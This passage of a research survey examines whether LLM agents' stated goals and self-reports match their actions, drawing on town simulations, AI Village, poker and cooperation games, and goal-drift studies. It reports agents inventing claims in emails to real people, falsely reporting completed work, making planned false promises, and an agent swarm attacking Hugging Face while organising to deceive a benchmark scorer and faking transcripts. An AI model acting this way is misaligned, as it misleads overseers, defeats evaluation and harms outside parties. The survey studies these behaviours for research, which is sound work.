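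However, the figure of 18 doesn't show that Claude agents are more dishonest than the others. One false claim sent to five neighbours counts five times, and all 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. The Claude town also had more time to accumulate cases, because it survived to the end while the Grok town died out within days. Akkil and colleagues recommend comparing rates per action instead. Their figures come from one representative run per condition. Other runs ended in broadly similar ways, but the numbers varied.

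In the 11 declared experiments, Claude agents knowingly spread false claims to see how others reacted. Their public posts were false, but their private messages accurately described what they were doing. The researchers left these experiments out of the total because whether an announced experiment counts as a violation depends on how "violation" is defined.

### False alarms and unkept offers

Fourteen of the 81 flags did not involve deception. The classifier had marked some accusations as fabricated although the log confirmed them. For example, an agent in the Gemini town complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, and Anvil had done both. All four flags for Claude agents in the mixed town were genuine offers of credits for votes, which may be corrupt but are not false. The classifier's input covered only 50 actions at a time, with at most 300 characters of detail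 for each, so it often left out the earlier events needed to check a claim.

The classifier probably also missed many false claims, so the number of verified cases is a minimum. A few batches failed and were counted as harmless by default, and subtle deception by omission is hard to spot in short extracts.

It isn't always obvious which claims are uncheckable. One agent boasted that it had rewritten the ledger. Akkil and colleagues class such boasts as uncheckable because they leave no trace in the records. But no tool in the simulation can alter the ledger, so one could just as well call the boast false.

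The records can be wrong too. Akkil and colleagues list a reference to a nonexistent agent called Lux among the mixed town's cases of misinformation. The town had voted on a proposal to create Lux, and the language model that keeps the town hall's records marked the proposal as implemented, although Lux never appeared. If the reference came after that entry, the agent who made it may have been relying on a false official record. Records that the program generates, such as credit transfers, are a safer standard than records that a model writes.

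The researchers also checked whether agents carried out the deals they offered. Agents in the Grok town made roughly 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. To count as completed, a deal needed an offer, a payment and either a matching vote or, for a bribe, the harm that the agent had paid for. Across all five towns, the researchers counted two completed vote-buys and no completed bribes, though both vote-buys are doubtful. In one, Flora and Genome in the Grok town traded votes without any payment. In the other, the recipient returned the money and did not honour the deal.

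Akkil and colleagues describe this as a gap between intent and completion. It is weaker evidence that agents don't mean what they say, because some offers failed when the other agent voted the other way or gave the money back. In other cases the promised payment never arrived, which does look like a broken promise.

### Hale and the vows against self-deception

The agents in MicroVerse made claims about their own character, and these are harder to check than claims about credits. Ng and colleagues ran the simulation three times at each of three levels of water cost, with up to 300 turns per run. Agents added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles, usually beginning "I will not". Of these, 27 (24%) concerned self-deception, more than any other subject. Seraveth, a former negotiator, vowed not to "rationalize inaction as strategy". Sela, a teacher, vowed not to lie to itself by calling its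 fear caution.

Hale, the water-trader, was the most extreme case, revising its identity five times in one run without completing a trade. It wrote that it had broken its boundaries through "reorganization" rather than by clear choice, and coined the term "search-theater" for appearing to search without searching effectively. By the end, it described itself as learning to distinguish reorganizing from real change.

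Ng and colleagues do not interpret this as self-knowledge, although it reads like an agent coming to understand its own failings. The two profiles in the reflection prompt encourage the agent to describe a change, even though the prompt adds that most reflections change nothing. The model's training to be helpful and harmless may also encourage this kind of moral language. The prompt never mentions self-deception, so the agents did not copy the phrase from it. But some of the vows resemble text the agents were given. Seraveth's vow to distrust its own excuses, for example, is close to a value in its original profile, "Trust no one fully, least of all myself".

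The study's methods further limit what the agents' statements can show. An agent can revise its profile only if it lives long enough to reflect, and Hale died before reflecting in six of its nine runs. The self-deception category came from a review done after the runs, and nobody has independently repeated that review. One person's manual corrections also affected the paper's more general coding of boundaries. The researchers didn't run a control condition without assigned personas, so it isn't clear whether the vows came from the characters, their hardships or a habit of the model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

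The log could at least show whether the vows changed behaviour. The environment does not enforce an agent's boundaries, so an investigator could count how often Seraveth waited before and after its vow about inaction. Ng and colleagues propose linking revisions to earlier and later actions, but have not done this yet. Counting waits would need care, because the program also records a "wait" when an agent misses the deadline for its turn. Hale's lack of trades is also ambiguous. A trade succeeds only if two agents on neighbouring cells submit exactly matching terms on the same turn, so Hale may have tried to trade and failed.

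### Emails from AI Village

In AI Village, agents work with real websites and write to real people. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the research initiative AI Digest started the project with four agents running two hours a day. It has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and memory file, and they share a group chat. They pursue open-ended goals such as reducing global poverty. No single log records everything that happens, but observers can compare the agents' claims with their emails, screens and websites.

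Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, describes about 300 emails that four Claude models tried to send to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of them contained factual errors or inventions. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. (AI Digest has since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.)

One of the false claims concerned a tool the agents had built to check whether people qualify for benefits. They offered it to charities, but only Heifer International replied, and it refused twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that Heifer had validated it. Over dozens of emails, this grew into claims that Heifer had adopted the tool and was deploying it around the world.

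Claude Opus 4.1 repeated the claim even though it had correctly understood the refusal it received from Heifer. Its memory file, which the program includes in every prompt, contained both the refusal and Sonnet's remark about "social proof". Like Mira in the Grok town, Opus had the correct information in its context, and its emails were still false. Sonnet's remark probably influenced what Opus wrote, although nobody tested this by removing the remark from the memory file and running Opus again. A second round of emails, about a puzzle game, had no misleading remark to explain the errors, yet most of the agents began fairly accurately and started inventing things after five to ten emails.

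Tekofsky also looked for the reasons in the agents' chains of thought. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up figures for the game's popularity, its reasoning text included only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", which is a purpose for including figures, and not the fact that there were none. Across 16 models, each run for dozens to hundreds of hours, Tekofsky had not seen an agent state an intention to lie and then lie. This is only weak evidence that the agents were sincere, because a chain of thought can leave out relevant reasoning.

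Agents also misreported the results of their work. Opus 4.1 claimed to be winning at mahjong without having matched any pieces, and Sonnet 3.7 reported a working controller for wheeled robots that it had never tested. OpenAI's o3, which often put itself in charge of group projects, announced that a public vote had gone in its favour, but Sonnet 3.7 checked and found that nine of the 13 votes were against o3. The errors often favoured the agent, but not always. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, then blamed faulty software for its difficulties and gave up, but it was pressing the wrong buttons. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes the same problem in October 2025, when agents kept struggling with supposed bugs that were mostly their own mistakes.

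Outsiders can check Gemini's claim that a broken button caused the failure, because the supposed cause lies outside the model. If the button works, the claim is false. Observers can't use this kind of test on an agent's claim that it acted out of curiosity.

Agents also sometimes get their own history wrong. *The Best Lack All Conviction* describes Sonnet 4.5 writing "As I mentioned earlier" about a comment it said a reader had left on its blog. Claude Opus 4.5 had actually mentioned the comment, 12 minutes earlier, and the comment was on Opus's blog. Sonnet searched its own blog, found nothing and reported the discrepancy in the group chat as its fourth "false completion". So an agent can correct a false self-report by checking it against external records.

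AI Village's review of 2025 notes that agents generally improved over the year. Models from the spring made up contact lists and abandoned their goals to work on spreadsheets, while models from the winter stayed on task and persisted through setbacks. We expect agents that succeed more often to make fewer false reports of success, but they may not be any better at explaining their own behavior.

### Goals that agents choose for themselves

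AI Village has several times asked its agents to choose their own goals. In December 2025, AI Digest (2025) required each agent to pick something entirely new and to note this in its memory. Before a similar week in February 2026, the operators urged agents not to sleep, wait or monitor. One agent then announced a "new personal goal", an interactive archive called the AI Village Time Capsule. The agent chose to make an archive, but the idea that it should have a project came from the operators. AI Digest had Sonnet 4.5 write the summaries of both weeks and warns that they may contain inaccuracies, so they can't replace the log.

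*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) studied agents that had been given no task. Six models each ran three times for ten cycles, with a memory and the option of writing to a human operator. The prompt told them they could do what they wanted, but it also described them as designed for "continuous exploration". In seven of the 18 runs the agent set itself a practical project, such as a search algorithm based on ants. In four it ran experiments on itself, and in seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. For these three models, one could have predicted the type of choice from the model's name, even if the agent described that choice as personal.

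One of the Gemini 2.5 Pro agents tested its knowledge of itself by predicting its first action in the next cycle. It predicted that it would write to the operator about predictability in complex systems, but when the cycle began it read its stored description of itself instead. The agent explained that it had felt "a strong internal pull" to return to its core identity before acting, and that this was consistent with its nature. The log shows that the prediction was wrong, but it can't be used to test the explanation, which would have fitted almost any first action other than sending a message. For the next test, the agent predicted only that it would use its memory rather than send a message, which was much easier to get right.

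Szeider also asked for self-ratings on a scale from 1, for no experience at all, to 10, for a mental life as rich as a human's. After the tenth cycle, each of the six models rated every agent's history as if it were its own. GPT-5 gave the histories it had produced an average of 1.0, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave them 7.3. Both models rated the same histories, so the difference came from the model that answered. Nobody could tell from an action log which rating was right, if either was.

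### Why agents broke into Hugging Face

Investigators sometimes have to infer a motive from thousands of statements that agents made to one another. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Three investigators working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

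An agent passed a task by submitting a "flag", a piece of data that proves a successful break-in. The agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags within hours of setting up a shared message board. They could then produce the right flag for any of their tasks, so they had little need for an answer key. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had obtained the flag in an unintended way. They called the scorer "STRICT_CAUSAL" in their messages and organised large projects to deceive it or tamper with it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects.

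The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. This is better evidence than a single answer to "Why did you do that?" because the agents wrote the messages while they worked, to coordinate what they were doing. The agents also already had the flags, which counts against stealing answers as the motive, whether or not their messages were sincere. They were apparently wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI had not implemented the check of transcripts, but a false belief can still explain an action. In Davidson's terms, the agents' belief about the scorer and their aim of passing make the attack intelligible, and the sequence of events gives some reason to think that this belief and aim also caused it.

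The inference still has weaknesses. The agents looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained faked passages, though only small ones. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, and some communication was missing from the data. METR's conclusion also concerns the attack as a whole, and some of the about 700 agents that took part may have joined for other reasons, such as following instructions from the agents that organised the work.

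### When the words match the actions

Comparing a statement with the log can show that the statement is false, that the agent correctly described an event, or that it did what it had said it would do. A match doesn't show that the stated goal caused the action, because something else may have produced both.

Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" on the first day in the Claude town, and the town adopted it. If Flora had written in its diary that morning that it wanted to make idleness expensive, the diary would match the log. But Flora's role description already set this goal, so Flora might well have proposed the tax without the diary entry.

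How much a match counts as evidence depends on how likely it would have been otherwise:

P(match | the stated goal caused the action) / P(match | something else caused the action)

With invented numbers, if the chance of a match is 95% when the diary's goal guides Flora and 90% when the role description alone does, the ratio is about 1.06, so the match provides almost no evidence about the cause. A match would be stronger evidence if an agent announced a goal that nothing in its prompt, role or model made likely, and then pursued it to its own disadvantage. Even then, an unstated cause could have led to both the announcement and the actions.

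The reason for Kade's thefts from Flora is uncertain in the same way. Flora did burn Kade's home and the library, and Kade accused Flora of this before stealing. Akkil and colleagues describe the thefts as retaliation, but they also attribute them to living among agents that broke the rules, since Kade had committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. Kade also had a role that involved taking risks other agents avoid, and it may have needed the credits. The log is consistent with all of these explanations. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to restart the town from the tenth day many times, leaving out the fires in some runs and Kade's accusation in others, and count how often Kade still stole.

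## Measuring in controlled tasks whether agents act on what they state

Nobody can compute what Kade should have done on the tenth day in Emergence World, so researchers often use games and other small tasks to measure how well an agent's words fit its actions. In poker, a program can work out a reasonable action for every hand. In a game with announcements, the program records each promise as a choice from a short list, so researchers can check whether the agent kept its promise without having to interpret a diary. But these tasks are brief and artificial, and the experimenters usually dictate what kind of statement the agent makes.

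### From a decision to an action in poker

An agent may make a decision that doesn't follow from its reasoning, or it may decide on one action and take another. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) measured these two failures separately in Texas Hold'em poker. The four agents at each table ran on the same model with different prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each played 200 hands, and DeepSeek-v4-pro, a slower reasoning model, played 50.

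One of the four prompts told the agent to think step by step, write a line beginning "DECISION" that named an action, and then submit the action in a format the program could read. The action named in that line differed from the one submitted in 0.3% of cases for Haiku, 1.8% for Flash-Lite and none for DeepSeek.

Wang also measured the mismatch in a more common way, with a program that ignored the decision line and guessed the decision from phrases such as "should raise". This gave mismatches of 26.4%, 22.0% and 33.3% for the same three models, but most of these were the program's mistakes. If an agent wrote that it could call but that raising was stronger, the program would often pick the wrong action. DeepSeek's long reasoning was especially hard to process, and the program found a decision in only 44% of it. Researchers who study long simulations usually have only free text, so they could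 easily make the same error and wrongly conclude that agents don't do what they decide.

The near-perfect match is less impressive than it looks because the agent writes its decision immediately before its action and can match the two by repeating a word. The decision line reliably predicts the action, but whatever made the agent prefer it had its effect before the agent wrote that line.

### From reasoning to a decision

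To check whether decisions followed from the reasoning, Wang needed a standard for what the agent should have done. The standard depends on two numbers. Equity is the share of the pot that a player can expect to win with its cards. Pot odds are the share of the final pot that the player would have to pay to stay in the hand:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

If the pot holds 15 chips and staying in costs 10, the pot odds are 10/(15 + 10), or 0.40. A player with an equity of 0.50 would win back an average of 12.5 chips for the 10 it puts in, so it should stay in. A player with an equity of 0.30 would win back an average of 7.5 and should fold. Wang's program estimated equity by simulating each hand 500 times. Its reference rule was to fold when equity was below the pot odds, raise when equity exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

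Haiku played another 50 hands, this time writing its estimated equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on separate lines. In one hand it gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.25. The rule calls for a raise when equity is above 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, so Haiku should have raised. It calculated the 0.30 correctly, but wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" it and called.

Haiku's 791 decisions agreed with the reference rule 60.6% of the time. Among the errors that Wang could interpret, 65% were like this one, with plausible numbers, a correctly stated rule and a decision that contradicted both. Another 19% came from a badly wrong estimate of equity, and 16% were borderline cases. In 97% of the misapplied cases, Haiku should have raised under the rule but did something more passive. On average, its stated equity was 0.22 above the threshold for raising. Poor arithmetic probably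 doesn't explain this pattern, since arithmetic mistakes should lead to raising too often about as much as too rarely.

Haiku explained the call as an application of the rule, but the rule favoured a raise, so something else must have led to the call. Wang suggests that a qualitative judgement, such as "a weak hand", overrode the numbers. If so, the stated reasoning was unfaithful even though it contained all the right figures. Similarly, Luo (2026) reports in *Represented but Not Used* that the relative values of the available actions can be read from a model's internal state even when the model prefers a worse action.

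I would not conclude from this that Haiku abandoned its own principles, because the rule wasn't Haiku's.

The prompt dictated its exact wording. The rule is also crude, since good players consider how opponents will respond to a raise, and calling with an equity of 0.42 may be sensible. Wang describes the rule as a fixed reference, not as optimal play. So some of Haiku's "errors" may have been reasonable decisions with bad justifications.

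Wang also infers that agents struggle to apply a rule even when they know it, but the support for this conclusion is weaker. Agents whose prompt contained a decision rule agreed with the reference in only 49.3% to 54.6% of decisions, which was never the best result among the four prompts. But this prompt told agents to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the scoring required a raise once the margin passed 0.05. An agent that called above that margin was therefore marked wrong even though it had followed the prompt.

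Wang is the study's only author, and the analysis of misapplied rules covers one small model over 50 hands. The 65% rate is best read as evidence that such failures can be common, but other models may have very different rates.

### Planned lies and changes of mind

When an agent breaks a promise, it may have intended to from the start or changed its mind later, and the action log looks the same in both cases. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases in *When Agents Lie* by recording what agents intended before they made the promise.

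One of their six games is the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order, but all five do better if everyone orders the cheap one. In every round, each agent first writes a private plan that includes its intended order and what it will tell the others. The agents then announce their orders one after another. Finally, each agent sees all the announcements and orders in private. A comparison of the three records gives four main patterns:

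| Private plan | Announcement | Order | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Honest throughout |
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Planned broken promise |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Change of mind |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Planned to break the promise, but kept it |

Shi and colleagues then calculate what share of the broken promises agents had planned:

premeditation rate = (cases where order ≠ announcement and announcement ≠ plan) / (cases where order ≠ announcement)

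With only two possible orders, an agent that meets both conditions in the numerator must have followed its plan. In three of the games, however, agents choose a number from 0 to 5, and the formula also counts some agents that didn't follow their plans. For example, it counts an agent that plans to contribute 0, announces 5 and contributes 2, although the paper's text excludes such cases.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 over ten rounds, with 20 repeats of each condition. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of five GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements, and more than 96% of these breaches were already in the agents' private plans. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to bear a cost or everybody loses, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken promises were planned. The agents may have intended to volunteer, then left it to others after hearing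 them offer.

Agents can break their announcements without acting selfishly. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements by announcing the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They averaged 2.99 points per round, just below the group maximum of 3.00, which is reached when everyone orders the cheap meal. The GPT agents averaged 2.00.

The private plans predicted the orders well, but we can't tell how much the plans caused the orders. The program showed each agent its plan again just before it ordered, so the agent may have followed the plan, copied it, or made the same choice again because it was the same model in much the same situation. Shi and colleagues warn that the plans may not reflect the process that produced the behaviour, so they call the premeditation "self-reported". They may also have encouraged deception, since their prompt had separate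 questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, and included an instruction to maximise its outcome.

In groups that mixed Claude and GPT agents, words also came to match actions, but only because the agents changed their announcements. Both models ordered the expensive meal in every round. At first, about 90% of their announcements were false promises to order cheaply, but by the fourth round all the agents were truthfully announcing the expensive meal. In a long simulation, an observer who saw only the growing agreement between words and actions might wrongly conclude that the agents had started to keep their promises.

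### Predictions in the Trust Game

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict how they will play a character in the Trust Game. The first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The experimenters triple that amount, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending more is a sign of greater trust.

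For the comparison at group level, the researchers asked a model how it expected some characteristic to affect the amount sent. For example, the model might rank people with high, medium and low openness to experience. The model then played 50 characters, and the researchers ranked the same groups by how much they had sent on average. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

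Here n is the number of groups and d is the difference between a group's predicted and actual rank. If the model predicts the order high, medium, low and the actual order is medium, high, low, two groups are off by one place each, so the correlation is 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

When the researchers asked directly about dollar amounts, the median correlation across characteristics was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0 for Llama 3.1 8B. When they asked about trust in general, without mentioning the game, the correlations were 0.80, 0.49 and 0.80, respectively. Explaining the game while still asking about trust did not improve the correlations. These numbers are rough because many characteristics had only a few groups. With two groups, such as citizens and non-citizens, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, so random guessing would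 give 1 half the time.

The models often predicted the order of the characters correctly but misjudged how much they would differ. All three correctly predicted how openness would rank the characters. But when the researchers asked for dollar amounts, the models misjudged how much of the variation openness would explain by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They generally exaggerated such effects when they answered in dollars. A model that describes open people as far more trusting may therefore play them as only slightly more trusting.

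At the individual level, a model forecast how much one character would send in each of up to six rounds, against a partner that returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5 each round if it had enough. The researchers averaged the size of the errors, so a model that forecasts $5 for each of three rounds and then sends $5, $4 and $2 has an average error of (0 + 1 + 3)/3, or about $1.33. For most combinations of model and partner, the error grew as the model forecast further ahead. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B against the partners that returned $3 and $5. Szeider's Gemini agent similarly failed to predict its own first action in the next cycle, although a model in the Trust Game predicts a character it plays, not itself.

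Mannekote and colleagues also put the models' stated beliefs into the prompt before the game. The correlation between belief and behaviour rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When the prompt contained altered beliefs instead, the correlations between those beliefs and behaviour ranged from −0.14 to 0.40. So stating a model's beliefs in the prompt can sometimes make its behaviour more consistent with them, but designers can't rely on a model to act on any belief they supply. The researchers expect that reasoning models, which they did not test, may be more consistent.

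### Agents that drift from their goals

The statements in the games concern one choice or a handful of rounds, but an agent in a long simulation is supposed to keep its goal for much longer. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. They assigned each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and then exposed it to pressure towards a conflicting goal, such as profit. Stakeholders might email the agent to complain about poor returns, but they never directly ordered it to change its goal.

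Each stock served either the assigned goal or the competing one, so the researchers could measure drift from purchases alone. They calculated the share of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that fit its assigned goal, and compared it with a baseline run without pressure:

drift through action = baseline share − share under pressure

If an agent invests 80% of its budget in suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A negative result counts as zero because the score is meant to measure only movement away from the goal. A second score, drift through inaction, measures whether the agent fails to sell unsuitable stocks it already holds.

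When the prompt simply stated the goal, the agents' scores for drift through action ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the assigned goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Drift was much lower when the prompt told the agent that the assigned goal was its only one. In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit for up to 64 simulated quarters and then return to reducing emissions. All except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially after long periods of pursuing profit.

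At the end of each run, the researchers asked the agent what goal it was generally following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether each answer named the assigned goal, the competing goal or a mixture. The stated goals broadly matched the behaviour. GPT-4o mini drifted most and named the competing goal or a mixture in a large majority of runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never drifted, and in 240 runs it never named the competing goal or a mixture.

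This result is one of the most favourable to self-reports in these controlled tasks, but it does not establish that the agents had special knowledge of their goals. The match is between average drift and average answers, so individual runs may have matched less well. The agents also had their trading history in context when they answered, and an outsider could have inferred a mixed goal from the same history.

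Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception in the hardest version of the test. Its inaction score was 0.72, meaning it kept many profitable but polluting stocks it should have sold. It still named the assigned goal every time, which matched its instructions and its purchases but not the stocks it kept.

An accurate description of drift may also omit its cause. When Arike and colleagues cleared the agents' context before the switch back to low emissions but left their portfolios unchanged, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier responses with meaningless text, agents became more likely to fail as the number of these examples grew. Both results suggest that agents tend to continue the pattern of their past actions, although the researchers treat the evidence from the meaningless text as only suggestive. An agent that claims to be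 balancing profit and emissions may therefore describe its trades correctly even if it kept buying profitable stocks mainly because it had bought them before.

### Questionnaires and stated values

Personality questionnaires ask for much more general self-reports. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models standard questionnaires and then tested their behaviour. In a test of risk-taking, for instance, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. In a test of sycophancy, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the same dilemma with a user's opposing opinion.

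Only about 24% of the links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction psychologists find in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance, at 82%.

Human psychology may be the wrong standard for judging models' self-reports. If models that call themselves agreeable were reliably less sycophantic, their self-reports would still predict their behavior, just not in the way human self-reports do. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this problem with a questionnaire about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. He compared 25 models' answers with 151 people's ratings of 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The average correlation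 was close to zero, at 0.09. Models did somewhat better at reporting how wordy they were, with a correlation of 0.40.

Contreras also had language models rate the samples. For responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with other models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Models may apply similar standards for responsiveness, so one model's agreement with another's self-report is weak evidence that the self-report is right. This is less of a concern for Arike and colleagues' study because they checked their judge's classifications by hand.

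For several reasons, a model's questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to its behaviour. *ActTraitBench* (2026) cites research in which models agreed with statements that contradicted each other, and *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites findings that models give more socially desirable answers once they can infer that someone is evaluating them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched questionnaire items to concrete scenarios that tested the same thing, and self-reports still failed to predict behaviour, which suggests that vague questions are not the whole explanation.

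*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) found a similar gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. Models first said whether they agreed with 56 values, such as equality and social power, in 132 scenarios that each combined a country with a topic. They then chose between two described actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. In a scenario about health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power as a value but chose the action that expressed it.

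The size of the gap depends a lot on the measure. Shen and colleagues report an alignment score of 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini, the best of their models, but they count only 1,144 mismatches, or 15.5% of all cases. The score is an F1 score, not the share of cases in which the model's statements and actions agreed. F1 usually leaves out one of the two kinds of agreement. If it did so here, the many values that the model both endorsed and acted on would not have counted in its favour.

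The "actions" are also just answers to another multiple-choice question. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) criticises this format, and prompts that mention the value in advance, because they can't capture what models do in open conversation. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found only a limited match between declared values and those expressed in decisions, among the people as well as the models.

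Questionnaires and poker seem to produce opposite results partly because they test different things. A poker agent has its decision in context when it acts, and the decision names the exact action. A questionnaire answer is general, and the model usually doesn't see it again. An identity statement in a long simulation is general, like a questionnaire answer, but stays in the prompt, as a poker decision stays in context. The closest test of such a statement is probably another experiment by Han and colleagues, who told models to adopt an agreeable personality. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. The same happened with self-control and risk-taking. None of these were reasoning models, and the tasks were short, but the experiment is a warning that assigning an agent a persona can change how it describes itself without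 much changing how it acts.

### Whether simulations need real reasons

Some researchers use agents as stand-ins for people, for example to estimate how residents would react to a new housing policy. They disagree about whether such agents need to act on the reasons they give.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that an agent that produces a believable opinion without an underlying structure of beliefs can't show which assumption the opinion depends on, or how it should change if that assumption were false. In their example of a simulated town meeting on flood insurance, agents representing renters, planners and coastal residents all settle on the same subsidy and justify it with general talk of equity, without mentioning that some people might lose their homes. A policymaker could mistake this for a real consensus.

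One paper proposes interviewing people about what they think causes what, then turning their answers into a graph of beliefs. In its example, someone believes that greater transparency about surveillance cameras would ease worries about privacy. If the simulated city becomes more transparent, the program updates the graph, and the probability that this person opposes the cameras drops from 0.7 to 0.2. A reader can follow each step. The numbers illustrate the idea and are not experimental results.

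Li and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that reasons composed after the fact are good enough. On this view, people often decide first and justify themselves later, so an agent that does the same may simulate a person more realistically, which is all that many simulations need. Li and colleagues reply that people's imperfect justifications still draw on memories, values and ideas about causes, while a language model's may draw on nothing of the kind. They accept that agents, like people, can contradict themselves, but they want it to be possible to trace how those contradictions developed.

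The opposing view seems right for some uses. A character in a game, or a simulated customer for training sales staff, only has to sound like a person. A forecast of how people will respond to a policy has to be accurate, and researchers can check it against real people's responses whether or not the agent gives its true reasons. But if they use the agent's stated reasons to decide which part of the policy to change, a plausible reason that didn't affect its response could lead them to change the wrong part.

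A graph of beliefs would not fully solve this problem. A language model that only reads the graph could state a belief correctly and still disregard it when choosing, as Haiku did with the poker rule. To prevent this, the graph itself has to determine the response. Even then, it would contain only the causes that people can report in an interview. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, for example, would have left out the effect of the stockings' position.

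## Editing the stated goal or reflection to see whether the action changes

The agents in the Diner's Dilemma usually ordered what they had privately planned, but they might have ordered the same meals without any plan. To find out, an experimenter would have to change the plan, keep everything else the same and have the agent order again, repeating this many times.

Editing an agent's stated plan would measure the plan's causal effect, which is how much the probability of an action changes when only the statement changes. Everything else has to stay fixed, including the environment and the agent's memory. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, keeps both fixed by branching a run. The branch shares its parent's history up to a chosen step, and each agent resumes with the memory it had at that step. *SocioVerse2* uses branches to change events in the environment, but an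 experimenter could also use them to edit an agent's diary.

The result also depends on how long the agent runs after the edit. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tested robots whose stored history indicated one target or another. Their early movements didn't reveal the target, but all 24 continuations under each history later went to the target that history indicated. An experimenter who checked only the early movements would have concluded that the memory had no effect.

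### Controls

A model can act differently from one run to the next by chance alone. Shkolnikov measured whether two open models ranked the true or the false answer to a question higher before the program picked one. The program sometimes picked the lower-ranked answer. When the sampling rule allowed the false answer to be picked, about one response in five was false. The experimenter therefore needs to run the original text many times, preferably in two batches, to see how much the results differ by chance.

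If paraphrasing the statement, which keeps its meaning, changes the agent's actions as much as deleting it does, the agent may be reacting to the wording or to the edit itself. Deletion also shortens the context and shifts the position of everything that follows. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, recommend filler text of the same length as a further control.

The most informative edit replaces an agent's stated goal with one taken from another agent. The new goal has the right form and style but different content, so an agent that follows its stated goal should now pursue the new one. The central point of *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* is that a change in a robot's action is not enough to show that it uses its memory, because a robot that does should move towards whatever the swapped memory contains.

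Finally, the experimenter has to find every copy of the statement. If a diary entry also reaches the prompt through a summary, deleting only the entry leaves much of its content in the prompt.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent called Ilse is the carpenter in a simulated town. On the twelfth morning, Ilse's diary, which the program loads into every prompt, reads "Today I will repair the footbridge." The experimenters save the simulation at nine o'clock, restore it 600 times and record where Ilse goes first each time.

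| Diary entry | Footbridge | Market | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first 100 runs | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Original, second 100 runs | 69 | 10 | 21 |
| Paraphrase | 70 | 9 | 21 |
| Deleted | 41 | 15 | 44 |
| Filler of the same length | 43 | 14 | 43 |
| Another agent's goal: sell vegetables at the market | 22 | 58 | 20 |

With the original entry, Ilse went to the footbridge in 141 of 200 runs, or 70.5%. The effect of the entry compared with deletion is 0.705 − 0.41 = 0.295. Its standard error is

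√(0.705 × 0.295 / 200 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 100) ≈ 0.059

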